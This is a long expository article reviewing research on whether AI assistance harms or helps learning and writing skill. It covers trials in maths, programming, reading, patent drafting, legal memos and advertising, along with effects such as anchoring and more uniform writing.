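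Lawson and colleagues found that Wang and Fan's meta-analysis included the same study twice, a study with no proper control group, an already retracted paper, and another meta-analysis. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, other critics listed numerous errors in how Wang and Fan had copied data from the original studies and urged the journal to consider retracting the article. A separate reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, found no evidence of a benefit after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

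The journal retracted the article on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. Its *Retraction Note* credits Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic with first raising the concerns, and says that Wang and Fan did not respond to correspondence about the retraction. By then the article had spread widely on social media, and other researchers had cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

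The retraction removes one estimate, but the others draw on much the same literature. For example, 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles are also in Deng's review. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, combines 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. After they corrected for publication bias, the average effect fell by about two-thirds, to 0.20 SD, with a plausible range from zero to 0.32. Individual studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a very large loss (−1.5 SD) to an even larger gain (1.9 SD). Ben Williamson's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published by NEPC, describes another audit, in which Patrick O'Neill concluded that none of the meta-analyses examined had a valid basis for its claims.

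Even the 0.20 figure covers every school subject and many kinds of AI, including software that predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't estimate how much AI improves unaided writing. Correcting for unpublished studies also doesn't fix the problem that some published studies let students keep ChatGPT open during the test.

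## Do the losses found in mathematics, programming and reading apply to writing?

The clearest evidence that AI can leave people worse at something comes from skills other than writing. In a randomised trial in Turkey, students who had practised maths with a chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who had practised without one. Other randomised experiments found similar losses among programmers and on a reading test. A study of Chinese teenagers, which was not randomised, found a much larger loss in their exam results. None of these studies tested writing by itself, so whether their findings apply to writers depends on what people lost and on how closely writing resembles solving a problem.

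### Practising maths with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran their experiment with Knowledge at Wharton's "nearly 1,000" high school students, whom they randomly assigned by class to three ways of practising. Some used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which answered whatever they asked. Others used a version with input from teachers that gave hints and held back the answers. The rest had only the usual resources, such as their textbook. Everybody then took an exam without help. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* gives these results:

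| Compared with students who had no AI | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17% loss is relative to the other students' average, which must have been low. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 SD, or about 5 points on a 100-point exam. The loss is modest, but the students had practised with the chatbot and should have gained something from that practice. Bastani and colleagues think the students used the chatbot as a crutch, getting through the problems without learning to solve them.

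The hints prevented the loss. Students with the hint-giving chatbot scored more than twice as high in practice as students with a textbook, but about the same in the exam (−0.01 SD).

### Learning a new programming tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

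The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. That gap of 17 percentage points means the AI group's average was about a quarter lower, not "17% lower" as people often report. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points. The effect size is 0.74, but with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

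The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code and narrowest on questions about reading it. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned from fixing the errors they ran into, typically three compared with one for people using AI. Some of those errors appear only when a programmer has misunderstood how Trio works. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

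The quiz had no code-writing questions, because the researchers didn't want small punctuation errors to affect the scores. So the AI group may not have become worse at writing programs. They understood less about the tool they had just used, much as a student who has AI write an essay on gene editing may know less about gene editing.

How people used the assistant seemed to greatly affect their quiz scores. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. The two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach.

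Other programming experiments haven't found this loss. Contractor and Reyes describe one by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), in which 69 learners aged 10 to 17 practised with or without an AI code generator over ten sessions. The two groups scored almost the same on an unaided test. In two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues (2025), German university students who practised with ChatGPT did somewhat better than the others, though chance could explain the difference. Shen and Tamkin's result may differ because they asked people to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to stop and study the code.

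### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online experiments, each about 15 minutes long. Two used fraction problems and one used reading questions from SAT practice materials. The AI group had a chatbot beside the questions that had been given the correct answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three final questions alone. Participants could skip any question, and their pay didn't depend on answering correctly.

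| Final three questions | People | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

(The figures are average shares of the questions.)

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a weak student with AI could easily solve three. This removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. When they used an unaided pretest to select people instead, the loss shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

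The reading experiment also used a pretest, and found a loss of 0.42 SD. People who had never had AI answered about 2.7 of the last three questions correctly, compared with 2.3 for people who had just lost access to it. Of the four studies, this one is the closest to writing, because writers have to understand their sources and notice what their own drafts mean.

But people don't forget how to read in ten minutes, and some evidently stopped trying. Even if they would have solved every extra question they skipped, though, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest may come from careless answers, or from the practice the other group had just had. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels harder once people are used to getting answers in seconds. They tested people immediately, so the effect might last for hours or weeks.

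In the second fractions experiment, most of the AI group (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. People who had the chatbot but said they didn't use it solved 89%. An unused chatbot can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at maths or more determined to begin with, even though an easy pretest hadn't shown it. The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the start, so asking for answers may not have caused their lower score.

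The adults who practised cover letters with AI showed no sign of giving up sooner when they wrote alone, perhaps because they could earn a bonus for writing well.

### Homework in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied a much longer period. They had 30 months of homework and exam records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. Nobody assigned these students to use AI. They started when they liked, and the researchers compared them with students who had not started yet, using a method called difference-in-differences:

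effect = (change in new users' scores) − (change in non-users' scores over the same months)

Suppose new users' average falls from 70 to 58 while non-users' falls from 70 to 68. The estimated effect is −12 − (−2), or −10 points. This is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. If students tend to turn to AI when they are losing interest in school, the estimate includes a fall that would have happened anyway.

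*Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports that after students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their time on homework fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Within six months, their scores in monthly closed-book exams had dropped by 20%. Scores fell by 24% in the high school entrance exam and 18% in the university entrance exam, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

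These effects are enormous. The Decoder's *A 26,000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that about 80% of students said they used AI by the end of the study. If each of them had lost 20%, the average for all students would have fallen by 16%, and teachers would almost certainly have noticed unless the exams got easier. The two-year figure also has to come from students who were already using AI for homework in 2023, because the records end in June 2025. Those students may not have been typical, since use jumped later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models in September 2024 and January 2025.

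The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks, which suggests that AI did the homework for them. Strömberg and colleagues found only small losses among users who spent as long on homework as non-users did. The fast finishers may have done worse because they had stopped caring. If AI did cause their losses, part of the reason could be that they studied less. At Middlebury, where everyone had the same 35 minutes, access to AI helped on average.

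The losses were largest in social science subjects, followed by science, maths and languages. Even the language results are weak evidence about writing, because a language exam can test reading and grammar as well as composition.

### Steering people away from answers

If delegation causes these losses, getting people to use the same tool differently should prevent them. Contractor and Reyes found six randomised experiments that tried this. One was the experiment in Turkey with the hint-giving chatbot. Hou and colleagues (2026) gave students a structured sequence of prompts, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) required them to take notes, and Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave them a tutor designed to guide them through the work. Gallegos (2026) and Franco and colleagues (2026) gave students written guidance on using AI.

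| Experiment | Effect on unaided scores, compared with ordinary use of the tool | Steered group compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gallegos | 0.22 | – |
| Bastani and colleagues | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | 0.13 to 0.14 | – |
| Bassner and colleagues | No clear difference | −0.07 |
| Franco and colleagues | No gain | −0.12 |

(Effects are in SD. A dash means that Contractor and Reyes give no comparison with people who had no AI.)

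In four of the six experiments, steered students scored higher unaided than people who had used the tool as they liked. Four of the six also had a group without AI, but the steered students clearly beat that group in only one, Hou and colleagues' experiment on construction engineering with 95 undergraduates.

Written guidance is the cheapest of these methods and the one a school is most likely to try. In Franco and colleagues' experiment, students learning Esperanto pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT after reading the guidance but did no better in the exam. Similarly, a student who is told not to have AI write an essay might ask it for an outline and a list of arguments instead, and learn as little about finding arguments as if it had written the whole essay.

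AI doesn't usually leave students worse off in experiments like these. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 experiments that compared students who had AI with students who didn't, and found a gain of 0.19 SD on unaided tests (plausible range 0.08 to 0.29). The 14 include the Turkish trial but not the experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues, because Contractor and Reyes left out studies of working professionals and general online participants. None of the 14 was mainly about writing essays.

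### What a solution hides and a paragraph shows

One of the fraction problems was (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10), and the answer is 49/120. Someone who asks a chatbot for the answer and types it in learns nothing about common denominators, because the number doesn't show the method. But if Owen asks for a paragraph about the swimming pool, he gets an example of how to write one, because he can see that it opens with the proposal, gives the cost and then deals with an objection. This may be why adults who only looked at an improved cover letter wrote better ones afterwards, while Turkish students who got answers did worse.

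However, a computer program also shows much of its method, and the programmers who had AI write everything still did badly on the quiz. They had little reason to study the code, whereas the people who learned from the cover letters had just had a lesson on what to look for. An example probably teaches very little to someone who is just trying to finish quickly.

Writing also differs from maths and programming in how much feedback people get when they work alone. Liu and colleagues showed participants the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers got error messages. People who practised without AI in those experiments therefore got immediate, reliable feedback, some of which AI users missed. A muddled paragraph produces no error message, so someone who writes without a reader may repeat the same fault for years, and loses less practice of value by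 delegating the work. This would help explain why people learned nothing measurable from practising cover letters alone. The maths and programming results therefore apply best to students whose teachers respond quickly to their drafts.

Finding ideas is much more like maths. Owen's proposal to close the pool from November to March is in some ways like the answer 49/120. Anyone reading the finished paragraph can see that the proposal is sensible, but not that he found it by asking how many people swim in winter, or why he thought of asking. If a model supplies the proposal, he may still have no idea how to find one for his essay on school lunches. Maths students are arguably better off, since they can look up how to add fractions, while no textbook has a procedure for discovering what to argue.

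### Which parts of writing are at risk

Planning therefore seems the part of writing most likely to suffer as maths did in Turkey. Students who take their argument from a model don't practise choosing one, and reading the model's argument doesn't teach them how to choose. The Chinese results suggest a further loss over several years. A student who has AI do their history homework may know less history, and so have less to say in a history essay, even if their sentences are as good as ever.

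The findings of these studies apply least clearly to putting ideas into sentences, because none of the studies tested it separately and the qualities of a good sentence are fairly easy to see. Grammar in a foreign language may be an exception, since a correction shows a learner the right answer but not the rule, which is closer to being given the answer to a maths problem, such as 49/120.

The best comparison for reviewing is the programmers' difficulty with finding faults. Someone who has never had to work out why their own argument fails may struggle to see why a model's does. The reading experiment is weaker evidence of this, because it may show only that people read carelessly for a few minutes after losing the chatbot. The loss of persistence may also be brief. If Owen gets two paragraphs from ChatGPT and then reaches his usage limit, he may well give up on the third, but Liu and colleagues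 didn't test whether someone like him would also give up sooner on next week's essay.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between disciplines in AI's effect on learning. This is weak evidence that AI affects learning to write in the same way as learning maths, because a difference can easily go undetected when the studies in each discipline are few and varied.

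Experiments on writing haven't shown the losses seen in maths. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment with 117 people in which Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to their knowledge, their motivation or how well they applied what they had learned to something new. The people with ChatGPT also checked their own work less as they went along, which the researchers call "metacognitive laziness." Shen and Tamkin report that Wu and colleagues had people write things like Facebook posts and performance reviews with AI, and found that the improvement disappeared when they went on to work alone. After very little use of AI, these people had failed to learn rather than lost skill.

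Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant and later tested them without it. Senior lawyers' unaided work improved, but junior lawyers' did not. Perhaps only the senior lawyers had drafted enough patents to recognise what was good in the AI's version.

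## Does an excellent writer gain from starting with a model's draft?

An excellent writer who starts from a model's draft might finish sooner, produce a better text, or learn something that improves their later writing without the model. One gain doesn't guarantee the others. A speechwriter might save an hour on every speech but write slightly duller ones and learn nothing. The evidence that AI saves time is fairly good. The evidence on quality is mixed, since weak writers usually gain most and strong ones sometimes gain nothing. The evidence on later skill comes mainly from the trial with patent lawyers and another with law students.

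### Three months of patent drafting

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. A patent has to describe an invention exactly while claiming as much legal protection as the owner can defend. Even a word like "must" or "essential" can narrow that protection, so lawyers check each other's drafts closely.

According to a detailed Korean summary by Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, 90 of 133 patent lawyers, chosen at random, got an unreleased Google writing tool called InFlow. It could rewrite passages, add text, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 worked without AI. Everyone drafted part of a patent after about ten days and again after about ninety. Then, without AI, they all corrected a patent draft full of mistakes. Attorneys from another firm graded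 the work without knowing who had used InFlow.

| Task | Who could use AI | AI group's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting after 10 days | AI group | 0.34 SD |
| Drafting after 90 days | AI group | 0.38 SD |
| Correcting a faulty draft after 90 days | Nobody | 0.45 SD for senior lawyers, none on average for juniors |

On average, junior lawyers gained more from having InFlow while they drafted than senior lawyers, who had at least seven years' experience. Lichtenberg's (2026) *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* quotes Autor as calling AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". But Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors with InFlow had more high scores and more low ones, so some may have learned from the tool while others relied on it.

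The contrast between seniors and juniors is much less certain than it sounds. Only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and just seven of those had worked without AI. When two groups' scores have the same spread, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

margin = 2 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

in standard deviations, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. For the juniors (7 and 17 people) this gives 0.9, so they could easily have gained as much as the seniors without the trial detecting it. For the seniors (22 and 45) it gives 0.5, slightly more than the gain itself. Adjusting for the lawyers' backgrounds can narrow these margins, but probably not by enough to establish that seniors learn from AI and juniors don't.

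The test may also have favoured the AI group. An AI model had written the faulty draft, and lawyers who had spent three months reading a model's text would have seen some of its typical faults before. Autor (2025) planned, in the registration *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, to have the lawyers correct sample drafts at the start and the end. But they did so only at the end, so nobody knows how good each group was at correcting drafts at the start.

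Correcting a draft is also different from writing one, so the senior lawyers may have become better at checking AI's work while becoming no better, or even slightly worse, at drafting alone. A lawyer with seven years' experience also isn't necessarily an excellent writer, since experience is only weakly related to performance.

Google also had an interest in the result. Lichtenberg reports that Google ran and paid for the study and employed all six of Autor's co-authors. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that the participating firms already drafted patents for Google. Random assignment and blind grading limit how much these ties could have affected the scores.

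### A better first memo, and a better second one

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, who teach law at the University of Minnesota, expected AI to leave students less able to reason about a legal problem afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), they tested this on about 100 second- and third-year students. The problem concerned servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay attached to a thing when its owner sells it. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, sets out the four tasks:

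1. Read five legal sources and write a memo summarising the rule, in up to 75 minutes. Half the students, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Answer six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Write a second memo in up to an hour, applying the rule to a client's case. Nobody could use AI, but everyone could look at their first memo.
4. Revise the second memo in 20 minutes. Everyone used Gemini.

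In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, Schwarcz describes how the AI group worked on the first memo. They uploaded the sources and asked Gemini for the rule, then checked its answer against the sources and asked about anything unclear. This is more careful than asking for a finished memo and handing it in.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better. They were also somewhat quicker to write. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a critic put the average times at 61 minutes with AI and 70 without, and objected that students without AI had too little time to absorb the sources. One of the researchers replied that the sources totaled only 12 pages and that the team had tested the time limit beforehand, but conceded that the team didn't know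 how long anyone had spent reading.

The AI group did better on the second memo, although the researchers had predicted it would do worse. Schwarcz thinks this is clearly because Gemini helped students understand the rule, and they kept that understanding when they could no longer use Gemini. The evidence is that the advantage disappears when the analysis controls for the quality of each student's first memo.

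But the students had their first memos in front of them. If Gemini had helped someone write a clear summary of the rule, that person had better notes for applying it, whether or not they understood it better. The analysis can't separate the effect of better notes from that of better understanding, because the advantage would disappear in either case once first memos are taken into account. The multiple-choice questions are a fairer test of understanding, since students answered them without the sources. From those answers, the researchers conclude only that AI didn't diminish comprehension.

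Even if students did come to understand servitudes better, the later task was on the same subject, as at Middlebury, so the result doesn't show that they would write a better memo about something else. Schwarcz told Law360, in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer". He is more cautious in the interview, where he says that there is still no evidence on long-term skill and that he bans AI for his first-year students.

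### Did the strong memos really get worse?

In the fourth task, students who had written strong second memos often made them a little worse with Gemini, while students whose second memos were weak generally improved them.

Schwarcz offers an explanation that he calls speculation. The students were tired after nearly three hours and had only 20 minutes. Gemini may have made their wording vaguer or more repetitive, and they may have trusted it too much. Because they knew what they had meant, they could easily read that meaning into a sentence that no longer expressed it.

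The pattern could also be partly an illusion. Grades depend on luck as well as quality. A memo with an unusually high grade is probably good, but it probably also happened to suit whoever graded it, so a second grade will tend to be lower. This is called regression to the mean:

expected second grade = reliability × first grade

Grades here are in standard deviations above or below the average, and reliability is the share of the variation in grades that reflects real differences between memos. A reliability of 0.7 is realistic for legal writing. In the patent trial, Park reports, two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.59, which would give the average of both graders a reliability of roughly 0.64 to 0.74. With 0.7, the expected grades are:

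| | First grade | Second grade if nothing changed | Second grade if AI improved every memo by 0.2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong memo | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average memo | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weak memo | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

A strong memo's score would fall by 0.3 SD even if nobody had changed the memo, and a weak memo's score would rise by the same amount. In the last column, AI has improved every memo, but the strong ones still seem to have got worse.

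Everyone revised with Gemini, so there was no group revising without AI to show how much of the change was due to luck. Neither the interview with Schwarcz nor the law school's summary mentions regression to the mean. If luck explains the pattern, the grades should be about as spread out after revision as before, whereas if Gemini levelled the memos, they should be closer together. Researchers could also identify the strong students by their multiple-choice scores, which don't share the luck in the second memo's grade. Midwest Frontier AI writes that revision made people "more average", which would be evidence of real levelling if it means that the spread of grades shrank.

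A separate experiment makes Schwarcz's explanation more plausible. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models revise essays from 2021 using expert comments, then compared the results with people's own revisions of the same essays. They represented each text as a point, with texts of similar meaning close together. People's revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

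This measure also picks up changes in style, so a large shift doesn't prove that the argument changed. But a small change in wording can matter a great deal in a legal memo. If a student carefully writes that a court "could" enforce a restriction and a model changes it to "would", the sentence sounds more confident but is now wrong. A weak memo contains fewer careful distinctions like this, so a model's edits can remove fewer of them.

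### Strong and weak writers with earlier models

Researchers had seen levelling before. In 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals two short writing tasks from their own work, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let half the participants use ChatGPT for the second. Choi and Schwarcz tested GPT-4 on law school exams in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023). Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories, some of them with story ideas from GPT-4. A later trial of legal tasks, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), used two newer systems, OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before answering.

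| Task | AI | Weaker participants | Stronger participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short documents for work | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Better and faster | About as good, but faster |
| Law exams | GPT-4 | Much better | Worse |
| Very short stories | GPT-4 ideas | More creative and better written | No clear gain |
| Legal tasks | o1-preview, Vincent AI | Better | Better |

Regression to the mean can't explain all of this. Noy and Zhang could compare the ChatGPT users with people who had done equally well on the first task and then worked alone. Doshi and Hauser measured creativity with a separate test, in which people had to name ten words as different from each other as possible.

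Schwarcz suggests that the change in the last row reflects better models. A model that writes worse than a good lawyer can't help that lawyer much, while a more capable model can help more people. If so, we can't infer much from GPT-4 results about what an excellent writer could gain from a model today. But the trials also differ in their tasks. Correcting a model's summary of a complaint is different from having a model polish a memo you have thought about for an hour. And the Minnesota students' strong memos seemed to get worse with a model newer than o1-preview.

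Time savings are more consistent than gains in quality. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) reports that ChatGPT made Noy and Zhang's participants 40% faster on average and raised the quality of their work by 18%. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made people consistently and much faster at legal tasks, but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly.

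These savings may not carry over to an excellent writer who cares about every sentence. Most of Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT users said they had submitted its text without editing it, which is quick but means the study mainly compares professionals' press releases with ChatGPT's. Someone who takes a model's draft apart, checks its facts and rewrites most of it could spend longer than if they had written their own.

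### Staying close to the first version

People who see one solution to a problem tend to stay near it, even when they could have found a better one. This tendency is called anchoring. In a 1991 experiment by David Jansson and Steven Smith, designers had to invent a spill-proof coffee cup. Those who first saw an example with a straw and a mouthpiece often put these features into their own designs, although the instructions ruled them out.

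A model's draft anchors a writer in a similar way, and how much the writer loses depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose a newspaper columnist, Ruth, is writing about the swimming pool in Owen's town. A model gives her a sensible draft that proposes closing the pool in winter to save on heating. She sharpens the opening, cuts a third of the draft and adds a joke. The column is very good, but it makes the argument that most people would have made.

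Without the draft, she might have gone to the pool at seven in the morning to find out who was there, and learned that one of the regulars was the councillor who wants to close it. She could still have gone, but with a decent column already on the screen, she had much less reason to. Owen loses much less by starting from the same draft, because he might otherwise have written that the pool is old and costs money.

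Zenan Chen and Jason Chan (2024) tested a similar question with advertisements. They had experts and non-experts write ads with a language model from about 2023. The model either drafted the ad for the person to work on, as a ghostwriter, or commented on what the person had written, as a sounding board. The researchers then ran the ads on social media and counted clicks.

In Chen and Chan's study, non-experts wrote better ads when a model commented on their work. Having the model write the first draft didn't clearly help anyone, and experts did worse with that draft than without it. The wording of the ads suggests anchoring, since people who started from the model's ad stayed close to it. This is the most direct evidence that a model's draft can harm an expert's work, but the study tested only short ads and an old model. Staying close to a newer model's draft might produce better ads.

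Getting the AI's version first isn't always worse. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which doctors and ChatGPT together made better diagnoses than either alone, but only when ChatGPT gave its diagnosis first and the doctors then reviewed it. The results were worse when the order was reversed. But a diagnosis is either right or wrong, so a doctor loses nothing by starting from a correct one and agreeing with it, while a columnist who does the same with a correct argument may still write a poor column because the argument is obvious.

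Anchoring should therefore do the most harm when a writer's strength lies in ideas or voice, and the least when the best version is fairly standard. An excellent writer of instruction manuals may be happy to start from a clear, conventional draft. A Leiter Reports reader, commenting on the Minnesota trial, suggested that AI revision favours competence while "blunting the idiosyncrasies that make for excellent" work. That would explain why strong memos got worse, if they really did.

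Ruth could try to limit the damage by deciding on her argument, or writing her own opening, before she looks at the model's draft, so that she has something to compare it with. In Chen and Chan's study, experts who used the model as a sounding board didn't clearly gain from it, but they didn't do worse either.

### Sameness and borrowed opinions

If many writers start from similar drafts, their texts may become more alike even as each one improves. Doshi and Hauser found that readers rated stories written with GPT-4's ideas as more creative on average than stories people wrote alone, but the stories written with GPT-4's ideas were also more similar to each other.

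Whether AI makes people's writing more alike depends on the model and the task. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write argumentative essays with suggestions from two OpenAI models. Essays written with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, were more alike than essays written alone, but essays written with the original GPT-3 were not. The text people wrote themselves was about as varied as when they wrote alone, so the sameness came mainly from the sentences InstructGPT supplied. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes did not find that access to ChatGPT made students' essays more alike.

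For most writers, a clearer text may be worth sounding a little more like everyone else. But Ruth's readers buy the paper partly because she doesn't sound like the other columnists. If a model's draft makes her sound more like them, she loses some of what she is paid for, even if a marker with a checklist would score the column higher.

Models can also affect which opinion a text expresses. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards it. The experiment shows that a model can change people's opinions while they write, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary model does this, because the bias was deliberate.

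Abdulhai and colleagues studied how people write with language models, without building in a bias, and found that extensive use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. For example, if 20 out of every 100 essays were neutral without heavy use, about 34 would be neutral with it. Heavy users were also more likely to say the writing was less creative and not in their voice.

Taking no side can be reasonable, and some of these people may have understood the question better after reading the model's arguments. If they chose how much to use the model, those who started without a strong opinion may also have relied on it more. But a neutral essay would be a poor starting point for a columnist or anyone else who has to persuade. If Ruth already knew her position, she could tell the model which side to take.

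### How good the drafts are now

The better a model's draft is, the less a writer loses by staying close to it. Most of the experiments above used models that are now several generations old, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro had a successor before the Minnesota paper appeared.

In *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 18 professional writers to edit more than 1,000 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The writers kept finding the same faults, including clichés, ornate phrasing, a lack of specific detail, and explanations of things the reader could already see. In a later blind comparison, writers generally preferred the professionals' edits to a model's, and both to the original paragraphs.

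So a professional can improve a model's draft, but the study doesn't show whether the edited paragraph was as good as one the same person would have written from scratch. Most of the listed faults concern individual sentences, which are the easiest part to repair, and removing every cliché from a dull scene doesn't make the scene interesting.

A later experiment by Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) compared models with writers trained in postgraduate creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of an award-winning author. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers had mixed preferences. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, both kinds of reader tended to prefer the model's passages, for quality as well as resemblance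 to the author.

This shows that language models can write literary prose that experts admire. The dull style of ordinary chatbots seems to come in large part from how companies train them, and a writer with enough published work could in principle train a model to draft in their own voice. But the passages were short and the style already existed. A model trained on Ruth's old columns might imitate them very well and still fail to include what she would notice at the pool this week.

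In practical writing, models may already match many professionals. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers for Google and Meta told a conference in October 2026 that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests. Both companies develop AI, and a conference remark gives little detail about how the tests worked. If the result holds up, a good patent lawyer could write better patents in less time by starting from a model's draft, though they would still need to catch any sentence that claims too much.

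Some writers object to starting with a model's draft, however good it is and whether or not readers can tell. John Warner, a columnist and writing teacher, argues in *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing* (2026) that writing is inherently human, and that people who let ChatGPT produce their first draft are doing something other than writing. For someone who writes partly to find out what they think, a better column may not be worth losing the chance to do that. A lawyer with a filing deadline is unlikely to share this concern.

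### A blank page or a model's draft

A direct test would randomly assign excellent writers to start from either a blank page or a current model's draft, then have people judge the results without knowing which is which. No published trial appears to have done this. The patent lawyers could use InFlow however they liked, the Minnesota students used Gemini to revise work they had already written, and Chakrabarty's professionals all started from a model's paragraph. Fortune notes that a recent advertising study also didn't test what happens when experts edit AI-generated ads.

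The researchers would have to choose the writers by their earlier work. If they chose people for doing well on the experiment's first task, scores would tend to fall on the next one through regression to the mean, which would make any method look harmful. Each writer could produce one piece with a model's draft and one without, on different topics and in random order, so that the comparison didn't depend on which group had the better writers. If the difference between a writer's two scores typically varies by about 1 SD, around 87 writers would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 SD. Separate groups would require about 350 excellent writers, who would be harder to recruit.

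The time limit could also affect the result. With only an hour, writers who started from the model's draft might do better because they would have more time to edit. With a week, those who started from a blank page could go and look at the pool. The fairest approach would be to let people take as long as they normally would and record their times, to show any trade-off between speed and quality. Having them all write another piece without AI some weeks later would show whether either method had changed what they could do alone.

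The judges should include ordinary readers as well as experts, and they should read several pieces by different writers together, since sameness is hard to notice in a single column. They should also see some of the model's drafts unedited. People who edited AI-written cover letters made them score lower, and an excellent writer might also make a good draft worse without realising it. If the unedited drafts beat both of the writers' versions, the best advice would be not to edit them.

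## What is writing skill still needed for when a model can write the text?

If a model's unedited draft can beat a professional's work, schools will have to explain why anyone should spend years learning to write. Brookings' *AI has rendered traditional writing skills obsolete. Education needs to adapt* argues that schools should teach students to write with AI, since nearly everyone will write that way. It says educators naturally want to prepare students for the world they know, in which people who could write a good document without a computer's help got opportunities that others didn't.

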